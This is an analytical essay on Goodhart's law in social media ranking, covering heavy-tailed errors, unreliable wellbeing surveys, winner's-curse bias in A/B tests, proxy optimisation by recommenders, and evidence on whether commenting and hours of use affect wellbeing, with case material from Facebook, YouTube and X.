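Very large errors almost never happen under a normal distribution, but under a heavy-tailed one they are rare but not negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that this difference greatly affects the results of selection. When the goal and the errors are both normal, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks towards zero as selection gets harder, but extremely slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising. When the goal is confined to values between 0 and 1 and the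 error follows a power law, whose density falls in proportion to x^−β, the expected goal rises at first as selection gets harder, then drops sharply and returns to the average of the whole pool.

Their charts use β = 3.5, for which the chance of an error above x is proportional to x^−2.5. At a threshold of 2, a perfect post (G = 1) needs an error of at least 1 and a worthless one (G = 0) needs at least 2, so the perfect post is 5.7 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 10, they need errors of at least 9 and 10, and the perfect post is only 1.3 times as likely to pass. At 100, it is 1.03 times as likely, so passing depends almost entirely on having an enormous error. With normal errors (SD = 1), the perfect post's advantage instead grows from 7 times at a threshold of 2 to about 15,000 times at 10.

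El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this model to estimate that, even if the measure and the goal correlate at 0.99, keeping fewer than about 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. A company would need a correlation of 0.99995 to safely keep only the top 1%. X's feed is roughly that selective, since it picks 50 posts from a few thousand.

These figures assume that the goal has a ceiling. If the goal instead has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1, and harder selection keeps working better. The ceiling may not hold for a feed, since a few posts matter enormously to someone, such as one that leads to a job or a diagnosis. But platform scores can have heavy tails, and it is hard to believe that the Facebook posts with scores near a billion did millions of times as much good as a typical post.

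### Errors that depend on the goal

If the error is related to the goal, a reversal is no longer ruled out. For normal variables the formula keeps its form, but r becomes (V(G) + C)/V(M), where C is the covariance of goal and error. If C is below −V(G), r is negative and a higher score predicts a worse post. For example, if the error's standard deviation is twice the goal's and their correlation is −0.6, the top 1% of posts by score average 0.3 SD below the pool on the goal. This could happen on Facebook if people tend to argue under posts they would rather not have seen.

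Errors can do harm even when they are uncorrelated with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail for worse posts. The most extreme scores then come mainly from the worst posts, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. The case is artificial, and they meant it as a worst case.

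El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender, closer to a real platform, whose users come to want what it has already shown them. The measure underestimated how strongly this happens. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the measure and the goal had a strong correlation of 0.8, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They call the example suggestive rather than compelling because they chose the equations themselves.

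### How reliable are questions about wellbeing?

Psychologists call r the *reliability* of a measure. They can estimate it by surveying the same people several times and separating what persists or changes gradually from what comes and goes between surveys. For a single question about life satisfaction, Lucas and Donnellan's estimates from four large national studies average 0.72, according to *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change*. *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* reports reliabilities above the usual cut-off of 0.70 for single questions about loneliness, compares them with a figure of 0.75 for self-esteem, and concludes that the poor reputation of single questions is questionable.

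Other researchers still prefer longer questionnaires. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* followed people with a standard five-question scale. Scores on the full scale correlated at 0.66 over the six years, and each question was less stable on its own. Some of the instability must reflect real changes in people's lives. In earlier comparisons, a one-question measure correlated with the full scale at 0.73 and 0.67.

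If a question has a reliability of 0.72 (the second row of the table above), using it to select the top 1% would give an average goal of 2.3 instead of 2.7, a loss of about 15%. That loss is modest, but reliability measures only consistency. Someone who always ticks one point too high is consistent, so systematic bias doesn't show up in the figure. The figure is also for questions about life as a whole, whereas a platform usually wants to know about one post or video.

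### Few answers, and predicted ones

Most users never answer a platform's questions. Facebook's panel had thousands of members when the site had 1.4 billion daily users. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the "extreme sparsity" of satisfaction answers. People may ignore even a well-timed question. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) reports that most users did not reply when the chatbot asked whether they had solved their problem.

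In an invented example, viewers rate videos from one to five stars, and one viewer in a thousand leaves a rating. Ratings of the same video vary with an SD of 1.2, and the videos' true averages vary with an SD of 0.4. A video with 100,000 views gets about 100 ratings, which gives its average a reliability, r, of 0.92. With 10,000 views and 10 ratings, r is 0.53, and with 1,000 views and a single rating it is 0.10. A list of the highest averages would consist largely of little-watched videos that one person happened to rate highly. The remedy is to multiply each video's distance from the overall average by its own r, which pulls videos with few ratings back towards the overall average.

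Platforms usually also predict the missing survey answers. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It has trained a machine learning model on these ratings to predict how everyone else would respond.

Such a model can reduce noise. The chatbot's engineers also filled in missing answers with a model, and training on the filled-in answers gave better results on held-out data than training on the original ones. This makes sense because each prediction draws on many similar cases, so the luck in any single answer mostly cancels out. If the noise in people's answers is unrelated to their behaviour, the predictions will track satisfaction better than they track the answers. Their correlation with satisfaction is their correlation with the answers divided by √r, where r is the answers' reliability.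 A model that correlates at 0.5 with answers of reliability 0.72 would thus correlate at 0.59 with satisfaction.

But the model has to predict mostly from behaviour. Suppose two people watch a video to the end, one absorbed and the other regretting it. If they look the same in the data, they get the same prediction. This error is systematic. It recurs for every video of that kind, so collecting more answers from similar viewers will not average it away. The chatbot's engineers warned against including, as an input to their model, whether a customer went on to ask for a human agent. This would have predicted the customer's answer well, but it was probably a result of the bad experience.

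### The winner's curse in product tests

Noise also affects which product changes a company launches. In an A/B test, the company shows a new version to a random group of users, compares them with everyone else, and launches the change if the measure rises enough. A change is more likely to pass if noise happens to raise its result, so launched changes look better on average than they are. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

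YouTube's pursuit of a billion hours of daily viewing shows how small the effects can be. Stray quotes Cristos Goodrow, its vice president of engineering, from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2017). Goodrow recalled that engineers looked for changes worth "as little as 0.2 percent more watch time", and that in 2016 they found around 150 small advances. YouTube needed nearly all of them to reach its goal. At exactly 0.2% each, 150 changes compound to 35% more watch time. If the true gains were half the estimates, the total would be 16%.

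The size of the inflation follows from the normal distribution. If a change has a true effect d, the test has a standard error s, and the company launches when the estimate exceeds k, then the estimates that pass are too high by an average of

s · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (k − d)/s,

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. Take a change that truly adds 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.1% and a threshold of 0.2%. It passes 16% of the time, and when it does, its estimate averages 0.25%. A change that truly adds 0.3% passes 84% of the time with an average estimate of 0.33%. The curse is thus worst for small gains and small tests.

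Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, uses this formula and then corrects the results of Amazon's 2023 tests on an engagement metric. The correction is the same r·m as before, but r is now the share of variation in test results that comes from real differences between features. It cut the estimated total gain from launched features by nearly 60%. It also changed which teams looked productive, halving one product group's share of the total and raising another's by about 40%. Kessler had no repeat tests to check these figures, which depend on the assumption that true effects follow a normal distribution.

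In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2019) randomly split each of 1,026 experiments by one product team into halves, so that they could check the results of one half against the other. In the first half, 168 experiments passed a loose test of statistical significance on a user engagement metric. Their estimated effects were generally closer to zero in the second half, especially in experiments with fewer than 20 million users. In a separate set of experiments, the 95% confidence intervals of the significant results contained the second-half estimate only 81% of the time. The best correction, which assumed that many changes do nothing, others do a little and a few do a lot, roughly halved the typical error and discounted the biggest gains least.

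*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) compared 167 experiments at Meta with later repeats on new samples. The original estimates differed from the repeats by 0.13% on average, and a correction that adjusted large effects less reduced this to 0.10%. Some of the remaining gap is noise in the repeats. Still, 0.13% is large compared with the 0.2% gains YouTube was looking for, though the companies' metrics and test sizes differ.

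A company can choose well even when its estimate is inflated. Suppose version A truly adds 0.10% and version B 0.15%, but the test shows 0.30% for A and 0.20% for B. The company launches A and overestimates its effect by 0.20 percentage points, but users lose only the 0.05 points by which B was better. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate these two quantities and find that picking the highest estimate is a good way to choose. Corrections matter more for predicting the effect of the chosen version, and no correction they tried was best in every setting. Some corrections add so much uncertainty that a manager can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing version.

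A company can check its claimed gains in watch time by comparing their sum with the total its servers record. It has no such total for wellbeing, and its tests of wellbeing are much noisier. If one user in a thousand answers a survey, the standard error is about 32 times what it would be if everyone answered. Most real improvements in wellbeing will then fail to reach significance, and the estimates for those that do will be much too large. A team that launches whatever shows a significant gain will choose mainly by engagement, even if it values engagement and wellbeing equally.

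### Noise and the Facebook record

Some of what happened at Facebook after January 2018 is compatible with simple noise. If the new points system was a less accurate measure of what users valued than the old formula, the feed would have got worse, as many users told the company it had. Noise would also explain why the increase in comments benefited people less than staff had hoped.

But independent errors are as likely to raise the ranking of a harmless post as a harmful one, so they can't explain why angry reactions were so much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. They also don't change what people write, but several political parties said the new ranking did. Nor can they explain why misinformation and graphic violence declined when Facebook stopped counting angry reactions. Removing a signal that was merely noisy would have improved the feed slightly across the board, with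 no reason for those posts in particular to decline.

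## What happens when a wellbeing measure is pushed to its extremes?

Noise makes a high score overstate the outcome, but under ordinary noise the post or feature with the highest score still has the best expected outcome. Extremal Goodhart is worse because, past some value of the measure, a higher score can go with a worse outcome. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen, model insufficiency and a change of regime, and both have simple examples on social media.

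### A curve that looks straight

Suppose that a person who spends x hours a week on a platform gains

G = x − x²/20

units of wellbeing. The formula is invented. Each hour brings a benefit, and the squared term stands for costs that build up, such as lost sleep. An analyst has data only on people who use the platform for between 0 and 5 hours. If those people are spread evenly over the range, the best straight line is about G = 0.75x + 0.2. Within the range it is never wrong by more than 0.21, and it accounts for over 99% of the variation in G. Survey answers are much noisier than that, so the curve would be practically invisible.

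| Hours a week | Wellbeing predicted by the line | True wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 15.2 | 0 |
| 25 | 19.0 | −6.25 |

The line predicts a gain of 3.75 units for every five extra hours. The first five hours bring that gain, but the next five bring only 1.25 units, and after 10 hours each extra hour does harm.

Adding up hours across users also hides the curve. Two people who each spend 8 hours a week on the platform gain 9.6 units between them. If one spends 1 hour and the other 15, they gain only 4.7 units, but a company that tracks total time would see no difference because the total is still 16 hours.

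### A different kind of post at the top

A change of regime occurs when cases above some value differ in kind from those below it. Comment counts are a likely example, since a few comments under a post usually mean friends are talking, while thousands usually mean strangers are arguing.

Suppose that of 100,000 posts, 60,000 get no comments and do nobody any good or harm, 39,000 start a conversation between friends, worth +1 each, and 1,000 start an argument between strangers, worth −1 each. The arguments tend to run much longer than the conversations.

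| Posts with at least | Conversations | Arguments | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 comments | 39,000 | 1,000 | 0.38 |
| 1 comment | 39,000 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 100 comments | 40 | 300 | −0.76 |
| 1,000 comments | 1 | 50 | −0.96 |

Preferring posts with comments to posts without them is sensible here, since it raises the average goal from 0.38 to 0.95. But a rule that picks the posts with the most comments selects almost nothing but arguments, although only one post in a hundred is an argument. An analyst who checked a thousand random posts would find only three or four with more than 100 comments, and would reasonably report that comments are a good sign. The BuzzFeed post that drew 16,000 comments in 2018 seems to have belonged at the bottom of the table.

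A viewing-time counter that keeps running after the viewer falls asleep would fail in the same way as the wind gauge in Manheim and Garrabrant's example, and the error would mostly affect the longest sessions.

### Optimising part of what people value

Both examples have a turning point because of the numbers used in them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general reason to expect one when a measure omits something people care about. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and a limited budget prevents all of them from rising together. An optimiser raises a measure that covers only some of these attributes as far as the budget allows. Eventually, it can raise the measure further only by lowering the attributes that the measure omits.

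In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The best choice is 5 of each, which reaches the limit (4 × 25 = 100) and gives a total of 20.

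Revenue is easy to measure, and the quality of engagement can be measured with more difficulty, so the designers optimise those two. At the maximum, revenue and engagement quality use the whole budget, at √50 ≈ 7.07 each, for a total of about 14.1. The other two fall to zero.

The path to that point matters too. Suppose the feed starts out chronological, with each measured attribute at 1 and each of the others at 7. The optimiser then raises the two measured attributes together and always uses the whole budget.

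| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Measure | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measure grows fivefold while the total is still improving, so the early results would suggest that the designers were right. The last 1% rise in the measure then lowers the total by 12%, because cutting an omitted attribute from 1 to 0 frees only one unit of the budget, while raising a measured attribute from 7 to 8 would take 15. Covering more attributes reduces the loss. Optimising three of the four would leave the total at 17.3, and optimising only one would leave it at 10.

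The theorem states that, for any level of value, however low, an optimiser that keeps raising a fixed and incomplete measure will eventually push total value below that level. It assumes that people always prefer more of each attribute, that more of any attribute uses up some of the budget, and that the optimiser pushes the measure as far as it can. It also assumes that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing value or takes more and more of the budget to increase. (Formally, for every u, the set of feasible states with a value of at least u must be compact.) Finally, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage.

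The last assumption is the most doubtful for a platform. In the four-attribute example, the omitted attributes end at zero, so a badly run feed that started with a total of 10 would still end higher, at 14.1. Users who feel badly served can also leave, which limits the harm the feed can do them and eventually lowers the measure.

The theorem also assumes that nobody revises the measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimiser can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in the measure is a real gain. If it can't, people can keep changing the measure to cover whichever attributes are currently worth most relative to the resources needed to increase them. This raises the total as long as the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for them to react. In the example, revenue and engagement were scarce and easy to increase at the start, so they were the right things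 to push until all four attributes stood at 5.

### Who supplies the engagement

A theorem cannot show how close real platforms are to such a point. One sign that a platform is close would be that the people who produce the highest scores differ from everyone else. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in how people respond to political news in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*.

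In May and June 2025 they recruited 432 Americans and asked their views on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. For each topic, participants saw ten articles about a single event, in random order, from outlets across the political spectrum. They clicked on one and said whether they would like or share it on social media. Participants on the far left would have liked or shared about 50% of the articles they opened, and those on the far right about 47%, compared with between 30% and 40% for moderates and centrists.

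That difference is one of degree, but a ranking system can magnify it. In a second experiment, with 1,534 participants, each article's position depended on what earlier participants did. One version used a single ranking for everyone and gave an article one point per click. The other kept separate rankings for the left, centre and right, and added 100 points for each like or share. Under that formula, an article earns an average of 51 points per click from readers on the far left, and 36 from readers who like or share 35% of what they open.

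In the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often and on centrist articles 15–20% less often. For right-leaning participants, extreme-right articles moved up from an average position of 7.7 out of ten to 3.2. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly.

The experiment introduced the reward for likes and the separate rankings together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. D'Ignazi and colleagues ran simulations to tell them apart, and the separate rankings had the larger effect. Participants also only reported what they would "like" or share, rather than doing it in front of their own friends, and the experiment did not measure their wellbeing. In the simulations, extreme consumption rose steadily as the reward for likes went from 0 to 100. The evidence therefore supports a gradual change in who decides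 what is popular, without a threshold where the harm suddenly begins.

### Feeds and stated values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared what X showed people with what those people said they valued. In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed a browser extension that collected both the posts from accounts they followed and the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. The sample matched the population on ethnicity, gender and party. A language model scored each post for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and the researchers compared the scores with each participant's ranking of those values.

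People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm made more prominent had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). In a repeat of the study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

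The negative correlation describes which way the algorithm pushed the feed, not what the feed contained overall. An algorithm can push against someone's values and still show mostly agreeable posts if it chooses among accounts they already follow.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The correlation for replies was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A like nearly always signals approval, whereas a reply may start a chat or a quarrel, as in the comment example above.

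Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely agreed. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. He said that the algorithm no longer favoured replies, and that X had recently multiplied the predictor by 15 for posts by friends, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If that is right, replies to friends and replies to strangers belong to different regimes, and a formula that counts them together will fail when it gives replies a lot of weight. But the claimed reduction comes from a post on X, not a published test.

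Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) put the finding more strongly in *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which opens by saying that the smarter the algorithm gets at reading behaviour, the further it drifts from what people care about. The study could not have found this, because the researchers collected feeds under one algorithm, did not vary how hard it optimised and did not follow the feeds over time. Their evidence about participants' own engagement came from 961 actions by 149 people. They propose a feedback loop in which angry replies bring more infuriating posts, and they say that future work must test it causally.

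### Longer viewing and happier viewers

Time spent is an appealing measure of wellbeing because people can stop watching whenever they like. YouTube's recommendations originally aimed at views, which rewarded videos with enticing thumbnails that people clicked on and then abandoned. In 2012 YouTube explained that it was switching to watch time because, if people watched more, "it signals to us that they're happier" with what they had found. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who had argued for the change, went further in recollections quoted by Stray, saying that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. Under that definition, more watch time always counts as more happiness, so nobody using it could notice when people watched more but were less happy.

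Watch time was probably still an improvement. Views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube adopted it, which suggests that many earlier clicks had been worth little to the people who made them. But the company intended from the start to push the new measure a long way. In 2012 people watched about 4 billion hours a month, and YouTube noted that the average household watched several hours of television a day, so there was plenty of room for growth. Its later target of a billion hours a day was more than seven times that rate. Much of the growth must have come from new viewers. For the rest, YouTube was relying on a relationship between viewing and happiness that it had observed, if at all, at much lower levels of viewing.

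YouTube later moved away from this assumption. It began adding satisfaction surveys in 2015, and in 2021 Goodrow wrote that "not all watchtime is equal", citing nights when he had stayed up late watching random videos. YouTube's *Recommendations* now refers to "relevant and satisfying viewing experiences". But watch time is still one of the company's signals, and it has a financial reason to keep it, because its advertising business works best when as many people as possible watch for as long as possible (Fortune, 2019).

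In 2015 YouTube stopped recommending sensational, tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time was down by half a percent. That drop was more than twice as large as the gains YouTube's engineers were looking for at the time, so a team that judged changes by a three-week test would have kept the videos. After three months, watch time in the affected group had recovered and begun to rise. Goodrow's 2021 article reports only the gain, which it puts at 0.5% over two and a half months.

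Short-term and long-term watch time gave different results here, apparently because viewers needed a while to find something they liked better. Long-term watch time was consistent with YouTube's own judgement that the videos were bad for people, so the episode is weak evidence against watch time in general and better evidence that short-term watch time can mislead a company.

Goodrow also denied that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking YouTube's rules, are more engaging on average than others. He noted that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. But a type of video can get few views on average and still supply a large share of the most-watched videos.

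### Wellbeing and hours of use

Wellbeing researchers have mostly asked people how many hours they spend on social media. Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026), in *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use*, analysed a 2022 survey of more than 270,000 15- and 16-year-olds in 47 countries. Among girls, life satisfaction was highest for those who used social media for less than an hour a day, and fell with more use. Boys did not show the same pattern everywhere. The Inquirer reported that light users also did better than non-users, and that adolescents average an estimated 2.5 hours a day. If the hours caused the difference, the typical girl would already be past the peak, and more time would be bad for her at ordinary levels of use, not just at the extremes.

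A study of 100,991 Australian students, by Ben Singh and colleagues in Adelaide, also found that moderate users did best. According to HealthDay, the heaviest users in grades 7 to 9 had higher odds of low wellbeing than moderate users, 3.13 times as high for girls and 2.25 times for boys. In grades 10 to 12, non-users also had higher odds than moderate users, 1.79 times as high for girls and 3.00 times for boys. However, as Reason noted, the study counted only use between 3 and 6 p.m. on weekdays, which leaves out evenings and weekends. That window totals 15 hours a week, and Adelaide University describes "moderate" as anything up to 12.5, so the heavy users were an unusual group who spent nearly all of that time online.

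Studies that follow the same young people over time find smaller differences. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* tracked 1,195 teenagers in Melbourne with yearly surveys. It estimated that using social media for more than two hours a day, rather than less than one, led to 6.3 extra cases of high depressive symptoms and 4.9 extra cases of poor wellbeing per 100 teenagers a year later. The margins of error were wide, at 2.7 to 9.9 and 1.1 to 8.6. In London, *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* followed 2,350 pupils from the age of 11 or 12. Those who used social networks for more than three hours a day had 1.47 times the odds of more severe depressive symptoms about two years later, compared with those who used them for up to half an hour. Because these estimates compare only the heaviest and lightest users, they can't show at what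 level of use in between the relationship changes.

Existing differences between light, moderate and heavy users may explain part of the pattern. *Prevalence of Social Media Addiction and Associations With Usage Patterns*, a survey of medical trainees in China, found more burnout, depression and insomnia among both the lightest and the heaviest users. But the lightest users also had more money worries and worked more night shifts, so their jobs could account for both their low use and their poor health. Some heavy users may use social media more because they already feel low, although *Rethinking social media metrics* describes the evidence for this as inconsistent.

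### A turning point or a weak average?

Wellbeing can rise and then fall with hours of use even when the average relationship between the two is weak. In the invented curve G = x − x²/20, where x is hours a week and G is wellbeing, the first ten hours add 5 units and the next ten take them away. If people are spread evenly between 0 and 20 hours, the correlation between hours and wellbeing is exactly zero, so a researcher who fitted a straight line would wrongly conclude that hours don't matter.

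A chart can also show wellbeing rising and then falling with hours of use when changing those hours would make no difference to how anyone feels. Suppose long shifts keep some unhappy people off social media, loneliness leads other unhappy people to use it all day, and everyone else uses it moderately. The chart would then have a peak in the middle. The surveys of teenagers cannot rule this out. The repeated finding that very heavy users fare worse is fairly solid as a description, but the position of the peak is not. It lies below one hour a day in one study and somewhere under 2.5 hours per weekday afternoon in another.

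The relationship between social media use and life satisfaction is modest. In the World Happiness Report (2026), the gap in life satisfaction between girls in the UK and Ireland with a strong sense of belonging at school and those with a weak one is four times as large as the gap between light and heavy social media users. Across all 47 countries, it is six times as large.

The case for a change of regime is stronger for comments and replies than for hours. People reply to both friends and opponents, and in the X data the two kinds of reply seem to reflect different values. X's former head of product says that separating them helped. But even for comments and replies, nobody has published measurements of users' wellbeing at several strengths of optimisation, which are needed to find where it peaks.

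Hours of use may also be too crude a measure to plot on a single curve. In Latin American data from the World Happiness Report, use of platforms built for contact between people is associated with greater happiness, while use of platforms driven by algorithmic feeds tends to be associated with lower happiness at high rates of use. Someone who goes from two hours a day to four by watching more recommended videos has changed the mix of what they do as well as the total time.

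## Does raising the measure make people better off?

Facebook's case for "meaningful social interactions" depended more on what people do on the platform than on how long they stay. In December 2017, a month before Zuckerberg announced the change, company researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) set out the evidence in *Hard Questions* on Facebook's blog. They wrote that people who spend a lot of time passively reading posts report feeling worse afterwards, while people who exchange messages, posts and comments with close friends tend to feel better. Researchers call this the active-passive hypothesis.

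A company can easily get people to write more comments, which will help them if commenting improves wellbeing. If the two are only correlated, the count will rise without making anyone better off, which is called causal Goodhart.

### The evidence in 2017

The most relevant study in the post was one Facebook carried out with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. People who exchanged more messages, comments and Timeline posts came to feel better supported, less depressed and less lonely, especially when they talked with close friends. Broadcasting status updates "wasn't enough", and people had to interact one-on-one.

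Two details in the post fit badly with the points score that staff were building at the time. The benefits came from one-to-one contact, but the score also gave points for long comments between strangers. It gave a point for a like, although Ginsberg and Burke cited a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health. They noted that the causes weren't clear.

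Verduyn, Ybarra and colleagues were more cautious about the benefits in their 2017 academic review, *Do Social Network Sites Enhance or Undermine Subjective Well-Being?* They defined active use as anything that facilitates direct exchanges with others, including private messages and status updates, and passive use as monitoring other people's lives without such exchanges. They proposed that active use makes people feel connected and gives them more support to draw on, while passive use invites envy by encouraging comparison with people who seem better off. They considered the harm from passive use fairly well established but called the link between active use and wellbeing "more tenuous".

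Both publications describe the same laboratory experiment, in which students used Facebook either actively or passively for ten minutes. The two groups felt the same immediately afterwards. By the end of the day, the passive group felt worse than before the session and worse than the active group. Verduyn and colleagues don't report that the active group felt better than before, so the experiment is stronger evidence that passive use lowers mood than that active use improves it. In a study that asked people several times a day how they felt, heavy passive use was followed by a 5% drop in mood, and active use made no difference.

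The best evidence that active use makes people better off came from two small experiments. In one, participants who posted more status updates than usual for a week felt more connected and less lonely. In the other, people who stopped posting for two days reported a weaker sense of belonging. Both experiments changed behaviour and then measured the result, so they address causation. But the participants were writing about their own lives, while a ranking system that rewards comments may mostly get people to respond to somebody else's argument.

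### The later record

The hypothesis has done poorly since then. Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens (2022), in *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, reviewed 40 survey studies published from 2017 to 2021, which reported 172 associations. They counted an association as support if it was in the predicted direction and not tiny (at least 0.10 in one-off surveys and 0.05 in studies that followed people over time). Only 44 of the 172 met both criteria.

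| | Associations with wellbeing that fit the hypothesis | Associations with depression or low mood that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Active use | 22 of 56 (39%) | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| Passive use | 7 of 46 (15%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |

Likes and comments, the behaviours that Facebook's score counted, were especially hard to classify. Three studies treated them as active use and three as passive use. When researchers used data to classify them, they fitted both categories about equally well. Valkenburg and colleagues also found a problem in the theory. Active use is supposed to help because other people respond with support, but reading their responses is passive use by definition. On this account, the person who benefits from a comment is the one who receives it, if it is kind.

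A larger meta-analysis, *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health, wellbeing*, pooled 141 studies with about 145,000 participants. Most correlations were below 0.10. Active users had slightly higher wellbeing (a correlation of 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people) and slightly more symptoms of anxiety (0.12). The strongest correlation, 0.34, was between active use and support received online. Receiving support is close to what active use consists of, and much less evidence connects it to how people feel overall.

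There is even less evidence about commenting. *Time Out*, a review of research on adolescents, found too little to judge how commenting on posts relates to wellbeing.

### Three explanations for one correlation

If the correlation of 0.15 is real, it could arise because interaction improves wellbeing, because people who already feel well interact more, or because having close friends makes people both happier and more talkative online. All three would produce the same survey results.

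The three explanations make different predictions about a ranking algorithm that gets people to comment more. If interaction improves wellbeing, the extra comments should help, at least if they resemble the old ones. If the algorithm raised active use by 0.2 SD, which would be a lot for one product change, wellbeing should rise by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 SD. If happy people simply comment more, the algorithm adds comments without making anyone happier, and the comment count becomes a worse guide to who is happy. If friendship produces both, the result depends on how the algorithm gets its extra comments. Showing people more of their close friends' posts might strengthen those friendships and so raise wellbeing, but showing them arguments between strangers would not.

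The January 2018 formula's closeness factor favoured posts from friends, which may act on a cause of wellbeing. The formula also gave points for comments, which are a sign of friendship but can have other causes. This would fit users' mixed verdicts on Facebook in 2018.

An invented example shows why a company may not notice that raising its measure hasn't made people better off. Let F be the closeness of a person's friendships. Let the comments they write be C = F + e, where e is everything else that makes people comment, and let their wellbeing be W = 0.3F plus other influences. F and e are independent, average zero and each have a variance of 1. Comments have no effect on wellbeing, but a survey would find that each extra unit of C goes with 0.3/2 = 0.15 more units of W. The company changes its ranking, which raises everyone's C by one unit without changing F. The company would expect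 a gain of 0.15 in wellbeing based on the survey, but the true gain is zero.

If the company repeats the survey, it will find the same slope of 0.15, because adding the same number of comments for everyone doesn't change the differences between people. The slope weakens only if the change affects people unevenly. For example, if the number of extra comments has a variance of 2 and is unrelated to friendship, the slope falls to 0.3/4 = 0.075. A persistent correlation is therefore poor evidence against causal Goodhart.

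Studies that follow people over time suggest that causation runs both ways. Godard (2025), in *A meta-analysis and intensive longitudinal investigation*, surveyed 495 young adults 21 times in a week. Active use predicted feeling more connected on social media later, and feeling connected predicted more active use later. The strength of these links differed significantly from person to person. Interaction probably does some good, but part of the correlation arises because people who feel connected interact more, so a company that attributes all of it to comments will overestimate the benefit of increasing them.

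### Is ranking selection or intervention?

Ranking a single feed is selection if the question is which posts are good. But Facebook's stated goal was for people to be better off, so the relevant states are people's evenings rather than posts. In the earlier example, a man's complaint about parking existed before the algorithm put it at the top of his neighbour's feed, but the evening the neighbour spent arguing came afterwards.

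Under Garrabrant's test, a failure is causal if it disappears when researchers select people who already score high on the measure instead of raising people's scores. A researcher who selects people who already comment a lot will find that they are, on average, slightly happier than others. A company that gets other people to comment more often may find that they become no happier. That failure would be causal, because it appears only when the company changes how much people comment.

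A score that counts quarrels as conversations rates the posts themselves wrongly, even for a panel of readers who never comment. This is regressional or extremal Goodhart, and a more accurate score would fix it. It wouldn't fix causal Goodhart, because a reader could rate every post in a feed highly and still be no happier for having spent the evening there.

Every failure of a feed is causal in a sense, because showing a post to a person always affects them. This makes the two kinds hard to separate in practice, but the distinction is still useful because it shows which belief was wrong. The company may be wrong about what a post is like, or about what seeing and answering it does to people.

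Platforms already have a great deal of causal knowledge, but most of it is about the measure. For example, a system can predict whether a person will comment on a post if shown it, and the company can check that prediction against what the person does. The experiments behind Facebook's 2017 points could answer a causal question, but they measured posting rather than wellbeing.

### Raising the count without the experience

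A company manipulates its metric, as the teacher did with the grade book, when it changes how it counts. Suppose users write a million short comments a day, worth 15 points each. If the company raises the value to 30, the daily total rises from 15 million points to 30 million with no additional comments. Widening a definition also manipulates the metric. Meta now includes viewing time in meaningful interaction, so a person who watches more videos in silence can count as interacting more.

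Changing the weights also changes which posts people see, so the total may rise for real reasons too. To separate the two effects, the company has to score the old and new feeds with the same formula.

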